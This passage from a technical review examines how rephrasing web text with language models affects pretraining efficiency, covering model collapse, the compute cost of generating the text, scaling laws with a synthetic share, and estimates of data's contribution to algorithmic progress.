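| Math problems with worked solutions | 15.3 |
| A table with a question about it | 14.8 |
| Nemotron-CC's varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 14.3 |
| Encyclopedia prose | 13.1 |
| Summaries | 13.0 |
| Nemotron-CC's passages of extracted knowledge | 11.8 |
| *No rephrasing: DCLM's corpus* | 13.8 |
| *No rephrasing: top-graded FineWeb pages* | 11.8 |

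The researchers compare each prompt with DCLM's corpus and conclude that most earlier prompts add almost nothing to well-curated web text. The last row is a fairer baseline because it gives the score for the source pages without rephrasing. Against that baseline, encyclopedia prose adds 1.3 points and math problems add 3.5. Repeated runs of similar mixtures had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points, so differences between neighboring rows may be due to chance.

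Four of the five best prompts produce questions with answers. Nearly half of the 3.5-point gain from math problems came from one benchmark, SQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a passage. Its SQuAD score rose from 34.5 to 53.8, while its HellaSwag score barely changed. SQuAD's passages supply the answers, so the model didn't need new facts to improve. The math problems probably taught it to read a passage and then answer a question about it, a useful skill but a narrower one than the average score suggests.

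Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation. The researchers searched for ten-word sequences that also appear in the benchmarks and found slightly fewer in the rephrased text than in the original pages.

Niklaus and colleagues also rephrased the lowest-graded FineWeb pages as tutorials. Mixing these tutorials with top-graded pages gave a score of 13.0, compared with 11.8 for top-graded pages alone. Tutorials made from top-graded pages gave 14.3. Mixing the tutorials made from the lowest-graded pages with more low-graded pages gave only 9.6. Rephrasing can therefore make a poor page worth including, but the model still needs good natural text alongside it.

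The benefit didn't shrink with model size in these short runs. Using tables written by a better rephraser, Niklaus and colleagues found gains of 4.7 to 5.2 points at every size from 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters. The smallest model scored 14.3 with the tables, while the largest scored 13.4 without them, despite using about 12 times the compute. But the largest model used its compute very inefficiently, with only 3.4 training tokens per parameter, so this comparison doesn't show a compute multiplier of 12.

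### Choosing the rephraser

If rephrasing worked mainly by passing on the rephraser's knowledge, larger rephrasers should produce much better text. Every comparison finds that the benefit of size soon runs out:

| Study | Rephrasers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.8, 7 and 13 billion parameters, from different families | The two smaller models gave lower loss |
| Kang and colleagues | Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion | 8 beat 3; 70 was no better, and worse for encyclopedia prose |
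| DatologyAI | Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion | Scores of 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Gemma 3 with 0.27, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | Scores of 13.8, 15.3, 15.1, 14.7 and 14.8 |

The studies disagree about the size at which a larger rephraser stops helping, with estimates from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The difficulty of the prompt may be one reason. Niklaus and colleagues found that a rephraser with 4 billion parameters beat one with 1 billion when a complicated prompt asked it to plan before writing.

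A rephraser's benchmark scores are also a poor guide to the quality of the training text it produces. DatologyAI compared four rephrasers with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the one with the lowest benchmark scores, OLMo-2-7B, produced the best training text, though models trained on the four datasets scored within a point of each other.

Of the six model families that Niklaus and colleagues tested as rephrasers, SmolLM2 gave the best results and Qwen 3 the worst, with both models at 1.7 billion parameters. Yet when SmolLM2 was asked for math problems, 23% of its outputs contained no digits, and one published example is a question about who the architect Paul Revere Williams was. Only 57% of its equations were correct, compared with 79% for Qwen 3. Correct content seems to have mattered less for these benchmarks than one would expect.

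Niklaus and colleagues blame Qwen 3's poor results on "template collapse", meaning that its outputs were too alike. Of 10,000 Qwen outputs, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and there were only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2. But the other families don't fit this explanation well. Gemma 3 had almost as many different openings as SmolLM2 and came second to last, while Falcon 3 had only 476 and came second. SmolLM2's developers had trained it specifically on rewriting tasks, which may be the better explanation.

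### Model collapse

Training on synthetic text may cause a language model to lose rare patterns, because the model that wrote the text reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, a random sample of 10,000 documents has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a sample without the fact can't learn it, so the text it generates to train the next model won't contain the fact either. Over several generations, the text becomes more uniform and errors accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues described this process, known as model collapse, in 2023. According to Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues later concluded from theory that even 1% synthetic text could cause model collapse, and found signs of this in a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories.

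Rephrasing should narrow the range of text less than writing from a prompt does, because every rewrite starts from a real page. If the page contains a rare fact, the rephraser only has to preserve it. Some narrowing still occurs. Kang and colleagues' rephraser chose each token from the most likely options that together made up 95% of the probability, and its output had a slightly smaller range of words than web text.

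The mixing experiments show no collapse from one round of rephrasing. In Kang and colleagues' fits, the mixture with one-third encyclopedia prose had the lowest loss floor and unfiltered web text had the highest, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Fitted floors are unreliable, but the mixtures also had lower losses in actual runs. The researchers consider the textbooks' poor results consistent with model collapse. But in their 1-billion-parameter model, a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, so any harm depended heavily on the share of textbooks.

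Natural text still helps when mixed with rephrased text. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on rephrased pages scored between 12.3 and 15.2, depending on the prompt, and beat models trained only on the source pages. Replacing half of the rephrased text with natural pages improved the results for all four prompts tested, with gains of 0.1 points for the math problem prompt and 2.0 for the tutorial prompt. HellaSwag scores improved in every case, presumably because the benchmark tests whether a model can predict how ordinary text continues.

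Long training runs may reveal problems that short ones miss. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens and found that BeyondWeb's lead over RedPajama kept growing, while models trained on less varied synthetic data stopped improving relative to RedPajama or lost ground. DatologyAI attributes this to the variety of BeyondWeb's styles. A simpler explanation for Cosmopedia's result is repetition. Cosmopedia has only 27 billion tokens, so supplying 40% of the 1 trillion training tokens took about 15 passes over it.

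All of these experiments cover a single generation, in which the rephraser learned mostly from human writing. None of them uses the new model to rephrase training text for its successor, and the theory predicts the most damage when this cycle continues.

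## The net saving after paying to generate text

Most reported speed-ups from rephrasing are based only on the compute used to train the new model. They exclude the compute a language model used to write the rephrased text, which can exceed the training compute when the new model is small. Both the saving of 5 to 10 times reported by Kang and colleagues and the threefold speed-up found by Maini and colleagues exclude it.

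### What a rephrased token costs

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, put both costs into one budget. The rephraser reads a source document and writes a new version. Both steps involve only prediction, so each takes 2 operations per parameter for each token. If the new version is as long as the source, each rephrased token costs 4N_r operations, where N_r is the rephraser's number of parameters. A run of D tokens with a rephrased share R needs RD rephrased tokens, so the total is

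$$C = 6ND + 4N_rRD$$

Dividing the second term by the first gives the overhead, the extra compute as a fraction of training compute:

$$\frac{4N_rRD}{6ND} = \frac{2}{3}\,R\,\frac{N_r}{N}$$

The number of tokens cancels out, so if the run uses each rephrased token once, the overhead depends only on the rephrased share and on the rephraser's size relative to the new model. As with proxy runs, the net multiplier is the gross multiplier divided by (1 + overhead).

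These examples assume R = 0.3 and a gross compute saving of three times. A rephraser with 1.7 billion parameters adds about 5% to the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving a net saving of 2.9 times. A 7-billion-parameter rephraser adds 140% to the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model, which reduces the net saving to 1.25 times.

Many published experiments used a rephraser several times larger than the new model. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter rephraser to write a third of the text for a 1-billion-parameter model. Generating that text adds 156% to the training compute, which reduces the saving from 5 to 10 times to roughly 2 to 4 times. Maini and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter rephraser, which wrote half the text for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and their saving falls from 3 times to 1.1 times. A 3-billion-parameter rephraser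 writing 40% of the text for DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter models would add only 10%, reducing the saving from 7.7 times to 7.0 times.

### Using the text more than once

A developer who trains several models on the same rephrased text, or makes several passes over it, pays for the writing once. If training uses each rephrased token k times in total, the overhead per use is 1/k of the figure above. For the threefold saving with R = 0.3:

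| Uses of each rephrased token | Net saving, 7B rephraser and 1B model | Net saving, 1.7B rephraser and 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25x | 2.86x |
| 2 | 1.8x | 2.93x |
| 5 | 2.3x | 2.97x |
| 10 | 2.6x | 2.99x |

Reusing text matters a lot for small models but hardly at all for large ones. The table leaves out the small loss of value when a model trains on the same text again.

Maini and colleagues made this argument for their own corpus. Generating its 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours, four times the roughly 6,000 needed to train one of their models on 300 billion tokens. They suggested that training a single 13-billion-parameter model, which normally takes about 30,000 GPU-hours, could save enough compute to offset the generation if rephrased text sped up training by 3 to 10 times. By their figures, the speedup would have to be at least 6 times.

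*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) extends the argument to published corpora, which other teams can use without generating anything. *It's All Training* (2026) describes one such corpus of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens based on Wikipedia articles. One of the four models its developers trained on it, with 594 million parameters, made about two passes and scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs. The models used equal training compute, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to generate the corpus. A 12-billion-parameter model wrote the corpus's questions. By the formula, producing 80 billion tokens with a generator of that size would take about seven times as much compute as training the 594-million-parameter model.

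### A scaling law with the rephrased share in it

To find the best share at each budget, Roberts and colleagues needed a formula for loss that includes R. Theirs has four terms:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E(R) + F(R,D,T)$$

The first two are the Chinchilla terms. The third replaces the constant floor E with one that depends on the mixture. With unlimited size and training, a model would learn to reproduce its training mixture exactly, and its remaining error on a test text would depend on how well the mixture covers that text. Natural text covers some of the test text better, and rephrased text covers the rest better. Adding rephrased text therefore has a cost and a benefit:

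$$E(R) = E_0 - \lambda_n \ln\left[1-(1-\rho_n)R\right] - \lambda_s \ln\left[\rho_s+(1-\rho_s)R\right]$$

The first logarithm measures the harm from removing natural text. λ_n is the weight of the test text that natural text covers better, and ρ_n is how densely rephrased text covers that part relative to natural text. The second logarithm measures the benefit of adding rephrased text, and λ_s and ρ_s are defined the same way with the two kinds of text swapped. In the main fit, λ_n is 0.024, λ_s is 0.011 and both ρ's are close to zero. The floor is then lowest when R is about λ_s/(λ_n + λ_s), or roughly one-third.

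The last term is a penalty for repeating natural text, where T is the number of distinct natural tokens:

$$F = P(1-R)^{s}\left(\frac{(1-R)D}{T}-1\right)_{+}$$

The fraction is the number of passes over the natural text. The plus sign means the penalty is zero up to the first pass and rises linearly after that. The factor (1−R)^s reduces the penalty when rephrased text dilutes the repetition. P and s are fitted constants.

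In this law, rephrased text lowers the loss floor but doesn't make loss fall any faster with model size or tokens. The runs support this quite well. After subtracting the natural-only result at each budget, 82 results from nine budgets lie close to one curve, with a typical error of 0.004 bits per byte. Because the floor is lower, the compute multiplier grows with the size of the run.

### Results with plentiful natural text

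In their main experiments, Roberts and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu as the natural text and took the rephrased text from Niklaus and colleagues' FinePhrase collection, which was generated with SmolLM2-1.7B. They trained models at five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs with eleven different shares of rephrased text, and also did larger runs on natural text alone. They measured bits per byte on Paloma, a set of 16 text sources that includes Wikipedia, web pages, social media and code.

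When the compute for generating text is included, the best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32% at 10²², because under the overhead formula generation adds proportionally less to larger runs. At the smallest budget, the compute-optimal model has about 0.3 billion parameters, far fewer than its rephraser, and a 30% share would more than double the total compute. At 10²² FLOPs the model has 22 billion parameters, and a 32% share adds 1.7%. The exact optimum for small runs is uncertain because there were no mixtures between 0 and 10%. Over 90% of the improvement in the fitted floor falls within that gap, partly because ρ_s ended up at the lowest value the fit allowed.

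The researchers then trained four models with 22 billion parameters and 76 billion tokens, at 33 times the compute of the largest run used for the forecast:

| Rephrased share | Paloma, bits per byte | Question-answering accuracy | Math, bits per byte | Code, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.061 | 61.9% | 1.328 | 1.042 |
| 32% | 0.983 | 62.2% | 0.842 | 0.587 |
| 50% | 0.988 | 62.0% | 0.820 | 0.568 |
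| 100% | 1.052 | 59.4% | 0.800 | 0.529 |

The predicted share gave the best Paloma result, which was 1.1% lower than the forecast. All four forecasts were too high by similar amounts, so the error didn't change the ranking. A share of 50% was almost as good, so estimating the best share precisely matters less.

On the fitted curves, a compute-optimal model trained on natural text alone would need 5 times as many tokens to match the best mixture on Paloma. It would also have to be larger, because the curves assume a compute-optimal split between model size and tokens. Together, the two increases would require about 32 times the compute. An alternative fit gives 12 times the tokens, with a 95% interval from 6 to 45. Generating the text takes almost no compute by comparison, so the net saving depends on whether the gross saving is real.

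The Paloma score is an unweighted average over 16 sources, and little of its improvement comes from ordinary text. One source made of program code contributes a third of the improvement, and five social media sources contribute another 43%. The eight sources made up of web pages, encyclopedia articles, news and scientific papers together contribute 4%. Their average improvement is 0.0065 bits per byte, equivalent to using perhaps 1.3 times the compute if loss on these sources falls about as fast as the overall average. Question-answering accuracy also barely changed.

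FineWeb-Edu contains little code or mathematics. SmolLM2's training data included large collections of both, and some of that evidently reached the new model through the rephrased text. A developer who has those collections could add them directly to the mixture.

A smaller test with DCLM's corpus as the natural text supports this reading. The best share of generated text was about 8%, and it lowered bits per byte by 0.006, compared with 0.083 on FineWeb-Edu. By the researchers' fit for that corpus, this gain is equivalent to training a 550-million-parameter model with about 10% more compute, but generating the text would take 16% more. If the gain stayed the same for a 22-billion-parameter model, it would be equivalent to nearly a quarter more compute, and generating the text would take under 1%. So on a strong corpus, these four styles of rephrasing would reduce the compute a large run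 needs by a factor of roughly 1.2.

### Whether rephrasing is only distillation

Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's output so that it picks up the existing model's abilities. If rephrasing worked only through distillation, it would be of little use to a developer trying to build a model better than any that exists.

The 22-billion-parameter model trained with 32% rephrased text had lower bits per byte than its rephraser on 10 of the 16 Paloma sources, with about a tenth of the training compute. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model trained on natural text alone already had lower bits per byte than the rephraser on 6 sources. The rephraser was also the instruction-tuned version of SmolLM2, which predicts ordinary text less well than the untuned version. Compared with the untuned version, the model trained with rephrased text had lower bits per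 byte on 3 sources.

A second set of experiments is more convincing, because the rephraser had almost no outside knowledge to pass on. Roberts and colleagues fixed the supply of natural text at 5 billion tokens. For each size of target model, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rephraser of the same size for one pass over those tokens. They then taught it to rephrase by fine-tuning it on 7 million tokens of rewrites, which a much stronger model, GLM-5.2, had produced from 1,000 of the same documents. The rephraser then rephrased the 5 billion tokens many times.

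Since the rephraser is as large as the target model, writing and training on a rephrased token takes 10N operations, while training on a repeated natural token takes 6N. Even so, with enough compute for 24 passes over the natural text, the best 3-billion-parameter run used 71% rephrased text. It made fewer than five passes over the natural text and trained on 81 billion tokens in all, a third fewer than the natural-only run. Its Paloma score (lower is better) was about 1.165, compared with 1.512 for the natural-only run after 24 passes and 1.241 at that run's best earlier checkpoint. At every model size, some mixture of rephrased and natural text scored better than the best natural-only run of any length.

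The natural-only runs may be weaker than necessary, because the researchers tuned their settings on a short run and scaled them by rule. These runs got worse after about three passes, and Fang and colleagues showed that stronger weight decay makes repetition much less harmful. Rephrasing also helped less with questions and answers. Natural text alone was better on these for the 3-billion-parameter model up to a budget of six passes, and for the smallest model at all budgets but one.

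Still, the Paloma gains can't be mostly distillation, because a rephraser trained on the same 5 billion tokens can add little information that isn't already in them. Swapping rephrasers also supports this, since the rephraser's ability mattered much less when the training data included natural text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on text from the 3-billion-parameter rephraser closed 52% of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model when all its text was rephrased, but at most 22% with the best mixture of rephrased and natural text.

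Distillation seems to account for much of the gain in code and mathematics when SmolLM2 was the rephraser. The best share of rephrased text rose to 100% for both, although fewer than 1% of the lines in that text were code. Frontier developers have no stronger model to distill from, so they should expect only the smaller benefit of training on the same content in new forms.

### SynPro and its measured costs

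Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, went further and trained the rephraser while the new model was learning. Their method, SynPro, starts with a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text from DCLM-Baseline. A 1-billion-parameter rephraser rewords each document and turns it into questions, comparisons or reasoning steps. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that are well written, faithful to the source and useful to the new model in its current state. When the new model stops improving, the researchers update the rephraser and produce more text, for a total of three rounds.

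Effective tokens are the amount of fresh text that would give the same average score on nine tests after one pass. SynPro yielded 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition for a 400-million-parameter model, 3.7 times as many for 1.1 billion parameters and 3.4 times as many for 2 billion. Without the reward for faithfulness, the figure for the smallest model fell to 2.1, so letting the generator add its own material did harm. When the generator was the 400-million-parameter model itself, after instruction tuning, the figure was still 4.8. This is further evidence that the generator doesn't need more knowledge than the model trained on its text, although outside models helped to score the outputs.

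The measured costs in H100 hours were:

| | 400 million parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training the generator | 26 | 29 |
| Writing the text | 33 | 89 |
| Pre-training | 162 | 496 |
| Total | 221 | 614 |
| Generation as share of total | 26.7% | 19.2% |
| *Same score from fresh text (calculated)* | *115* | *501* |

The last row is the number of effective tokens multiplied by the measured training compute per token. SynPro took 1.9 times as much compute as fresh text would have needed at 400 million parameters, and 1.2 times as much at 1.1 billion, so it saves text but not compute. There is no compute multiplier relative to repetition, because repetition stopped improving the smaller model after about 37 hours and never reached SynPro's score.

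At 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, SynPro even beat training on an equal number of fresh tokens. The 2-billion-parameter SynPro model scored higher than the fresh-text model on CommonsenseQA (47.3% compared with 41.7%) but lower on HellaSwag (53.9% compared with 56.5%). As in other rephrasing experiments, the method helped more with answering questions than with continuing ordinary text.

### The projection that paraphrases stop working

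Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about large models. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on a fixed corpus, adding either repeated text or up to 16 paraphrases of each document by SmolLM2. For both, they used Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text, in which R* (unrelated to the rephrased share R) is the most that any amount of added text can be worth, as a multiple of the corpus. Instead of a constant of about 15, their R* depends on the number of distinct tokens D and the model size N:

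$$R^{*} = K\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho}N^{\sigma}$$

K, ρ and σ are fitted constants. R* shrinks as the model or the corpus grows, and for paraphrases it shrinks much faster. With 20 distinct tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give these ceilings:

| Model size | Repeated text | Paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

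Under this law, unlimited paraphrases would help a 7-billion-parameter model only as much as 3% more text. Counting the compute needed to write them, which Qin and colleagues leave out, would reduce the benefit further. They conclude that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above.

Roberts and colleagues reply with their 22-billion-parameter run, in which replacing a third of the natural text with rephrased text lowered Paloma bits per byte from 1.061 to 0.983. Under Qin and colleagues' law, a paraphrased token is never worth more than a fresh one, so the law can't produce such a result at any model size. But that run had plentiful natural text, while the projection is about a corpus that has run out. The largest model in the limited-data experiments had 3 billion parameters, so nobody has yet tested the projection directly.

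The choice of test text probably explains much of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues measured loss on held-out documents from their own training corpus. The floor term E(R) is always lowest at R = 0 on such documents, because no other text resembles them as closely as the rest of the corpus does. On the Paloma sources closest to ordinary web text, the 22-billion-parameter models with and without rephrased text were nearly equal. Qin and colleagues also found that their loss predicted benchmark scores equally well for repeated and paraphrased text, which counts against this explanation. However, they checked this only on models of up to 600 million parameters, and extrapolating to models twelve times larger could be far off.

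### Costs outside the formula

The formula 6ND + 4N_rRD is a lower bound on the compute a developer uses. It assumes that the output is as long as the source and that the instructions to the rephraser are short. It also omits discarded outputs and the trial runs used to choose prompts. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* used 23,700 H100 hours for 15 such runs.

The formula also assumes that a chip performs operations as fast when generating text as when training. Generation is often slower, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Maini and colleagues generated 3 million tokens per hour on each A100 chip with a 7-billion-parameter model. This is about 23 trillion useful operations per second, or 7% of the chip's peak speed, whereas large training runs often reach 40 or 50%. Newer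 software has narrowed the gap. Yu and Xiong measured an earlier rephrasing method, RePro, with a generator the same size as the 1.1-billion-parameter model being trained. The generator took 1.1 times as long to process a set of documents as the model took to train on them, compared with the 0.67 times given by the formula.

Most of the compute left out of the total went into training the rephraser. Training SmolLM2 took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, 11 times as much as the 22-billion-parameter run that used its text. Leaving this out is reasonable when the rephraser already exists and many projects share it, but a developer who has to build one should count it. In the limited-data experiments, the rephraser trained for one pass over the natural text, so including it would add a third to a budget of three passes but only 4% to a budget of 24 passes.

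## How much past progress and released models owe to data

Developers needed much less compute in 2025 than in 2019 to reach the same test score. Better training text was only one reason. Researchers also improved the networks and the training programs, so comparing an old model with a new one can't show how much of the reduction came from data. Measuring that requires training old networks on new text and new networks on old text.

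### Crossing seven recipes with seven corpora

Researchers published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an open model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and a public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The first corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, whose developers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

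The researchers trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. For each combination of recipe and corpus, they tried several model sizes at each budget and kept the model with the lowest loss on held-out text from its own corpus. They compared the combinations on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. They calculated the compute multiplier from the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or corpus reached the older one's score.

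| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier at 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both | about 15x | 1.57x |

Each yearly rate is the sixth root of the total gain, since six years separate the first and last versions. The 15x figure is the measured joint rate of 1.57x per year, compounded over the same six years.

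The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and adding a recipe effect to a corpus effect explained 88% of the variance in scores. But independent compute savings should multiply to 12.0 × 3.7 = 44, about three times the joint figure. Effects that add in score points multiply in compute only if the score curves are straight and parallel, and these evidently aren't.

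Because of this overlap, the split between data and models depends on which changes first. If each separate multiplier starts from the 2019 combination, data provides 92% of the joint saving on a logarithmic scale when the corpus changes first, but only 52% when the recipe changes first. The joint rate is uncertain enough that this second share could be slightly below half.

The choice of tests also favors some corpora. The Pile, which mixes 22 sources including scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse on OLMES than the older and simpler OpenWebText. OLMES questions are in ordinary English, so training on patents helps little. The researchers expect very different numbers on tests of coding or problem solving. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, GPT-NeoX's recipe did worse on OLMES than GPT-2's despite a lower held-out loss on FineWeb-Edu, so some of the year-to-year differences are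 probably noise.

### What the comparison leaves out

The 3.7x figure for models is low partly because of how the study was designed. The researchers optimized model size for every combination, so even the 2019 recipe benefited from Chinchilla's 2022 finding about how to split compute between model size and training data. They also used one tokenizer throughout, which leaves out any gains from better tokenizers. The figure also doesn't count reductions in the compute needed to run a finished model.

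In their own assessment, the main achievement of model research was to make large training runs possible. As networks, clusters and runs grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory. A technique that prevents this may save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, where a compute-optimal model has roughly 300 million parameters and the older recipe works well enough. At a much larger budget, the older recipe might fail completely, and then no amount of extra compute would let it match the new one.

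The data multiplier could shrink with scale, because large models need less filtering and long training runs would have to repeat strictly filtered text many times. The researchers add that frontier models train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens.

Scale also has an opposite effect on this comparison, because OpenWebText is too small for large training runs. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 20 tokens per parameter, a model trains on about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. At 10²⁵ FLOPs it would train on nearly 6 trillion, or about 640 passes over OpenWebText. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, OpenWebText can never be worth more than about 144 billion fresh tokens, however often it is repeated. A modern corpus would therefore have an enormous advantage, but mostly because it has more text. The 12x measures only better selection from the web, since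 the researchers didn't test synthetic text or text from new sources.

### Estimates from the historical record

Larger estimates of progress come from statistics on existing models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia text and Penn Treebank, an older language-modeling test. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which both parameters and tokens become more valuable each year. For tokens, the formula is

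$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year and β' is the fitted rate of improvement. This is the exchange rate q again, except that q depends on the year instead of the corpus.

The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolate this kind of trend to a roughly 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but they never directly observed a saving that large.

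Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement between pairs of models into contributions from more parameters, more tokens, better use of parameters and better use of tokens. From a 2012 network to GPT-3, better use of tokens contributed 16.8% of the improvement and better use of parameters 2.1%. In nearly every pair they compared, better use of tokens contributed about seven times as much as better use of parameters. Better data could explain this, but so could a better network that learns more from each token of the same text. They say that their method can't distinguish the two, and that their measured savings include both.

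Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the savings by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small networks and removed one improvement at a time, such as a newer optimizer or a newer way of encoding word order. Together, the tested changes cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 given by multiplying their individual savings. The September 2026 experiment shows the same kind of overlap between the savings from data and those from models.

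Two changes helped more in larger runs. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. The second was adopting Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and training tokens, in place of an earlier rule that favored larger models and fewer tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 compute levels, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the first change cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 and the second by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these by 2.6 for everything else they included gives a total of about 3,360. They extrapolated these estimates from transformers with at most 29 million parameters.

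| Source | Period | Data separated from algorithms? | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 experiment | 2019–2025 | Yes | About 15x at 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
| Ho and colleagues | 2014–2023 | No, both included | 22,000x, extrapolated |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Data excluded | 7.9x in small runs; 3,360x extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs |

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. They judged from Li and colleagues' results that most older web corpora are within a factor of 3 of each other, but left this out of their total because they considered it too uncertain. They do include it in one rough estimate for small runs, which combines it with published figures for other changes and comes to about 76x. A 3x saving from data would be a quarter of that estimate on a logarithmic scale. If the saving were still 3x at 2023 compute levels, it would be only an eighth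 of the larger total.

These shares are consistent with the larger one in the September 2026 experiment, because that experiment starts in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM. The two experiments also found fairly similar savings, only a few-fold, from ordinary improvements to the transformer. If the savings from the Chinchilla split and the September experiment's 3.7x for recipes multiplied fully, model improvements since 2019 would have cut the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of about 14, slightly more than the factor of 12 from data. Data may therefore rank above model improvements only in small runs.

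Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection could explain some of the 6.5-fold gap between the historical saving they account for, 3,360x, and Ho and colleagues' 22,000x. However, the 3,360x covers eleven years, while the 22,000x covers nine. If the compute needed had halved every eight months for eleven years, the saving would be about 93,000x, which leaves a factor of 28 unexplained.

The historical estimate is so uncertain that the gap may not exist. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argued in 2025 that developers with more compute also tend to use better methods. The estimate of progress from better methods may therefore include gains that came from compute, and correcting for this could lower it roughly tenfold. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula also assumes that an improvement cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, but versions with changing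 exponents fit their data nearly as well.

Ho has since moved toward data as an explanation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Unlike the earlier estimate, this one includes training after pre-training. At tenfold a year, the compute needed would have fallen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too much to be explained by the differences between two fairly similar architectures.

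The article's evidence that data contributed to progress is mostly indirect. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, and models such as phi reached high scores after training on synthetic text. Models' abilities also improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Better data explains that improvement more easily than techniques that depend on scale do. But some of the studies that found rapid progress tried to exclude models trained on synthetic text or on another model's outputs. If the exclusions worked, those two kinds of data can't explain the rapid progress these studies found.

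### Magic's and DatologyAI's claims

Companies also publish efficiency figures for complete training methods. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a company building coding agents reports that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The smaller run would cost roughly $0.5 million. Magic compared models by bits per byte on private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to unpublished math problems. These are some of its multipliers:

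| Test text | Over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Over Kimi K2 | Over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48x | 31x | 47x |
| Worked math solutions | 127x | 58x | 15x |
| Computer science papers | 120x | 108x | 69x |
| Physics papers | 29x | 29x | 24x |
| Math papers | 21x | 16x | 22x |

Magic attributes its multipliers to dozens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data together, but the differences between rows suggest that data matters. The multiplier over DeepSeek is nearly six times as large for computer science papers as for math papers. If a better network acted simply like extra compute, the multiplier would be the same on every kind of text. A corpus with more material on computing would produce the difference between the two fields. Magic wants its model to be good at coding and AI research, and it uses tests like these to find gaps in its corpus.

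The spread still doesn't measure data's share of the saving, because better data may account for part of the gain common to all rows. The ratios also depend on the rivals' training mixtures. On worked math solutions, for example, the multiplier is 127 over DeepSeek and 15 over Nemotron. Kimi K2's developers had rephrased some of their training text, so the baselines include data improvements too.

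The multipliers are also sensitive to small differences in loss. On private code, Magic's model improved from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte when compute rose tenfold. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202. If DeepSeek's score were 1% better, the multiplier would fall from 48 to about 27. Magic found faults in some of the software for running the open models and worked with another company to check the scores.

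Part of the multiplier may also come from overtraining, as it did when Li and colleagues compared their model with Llama 3.

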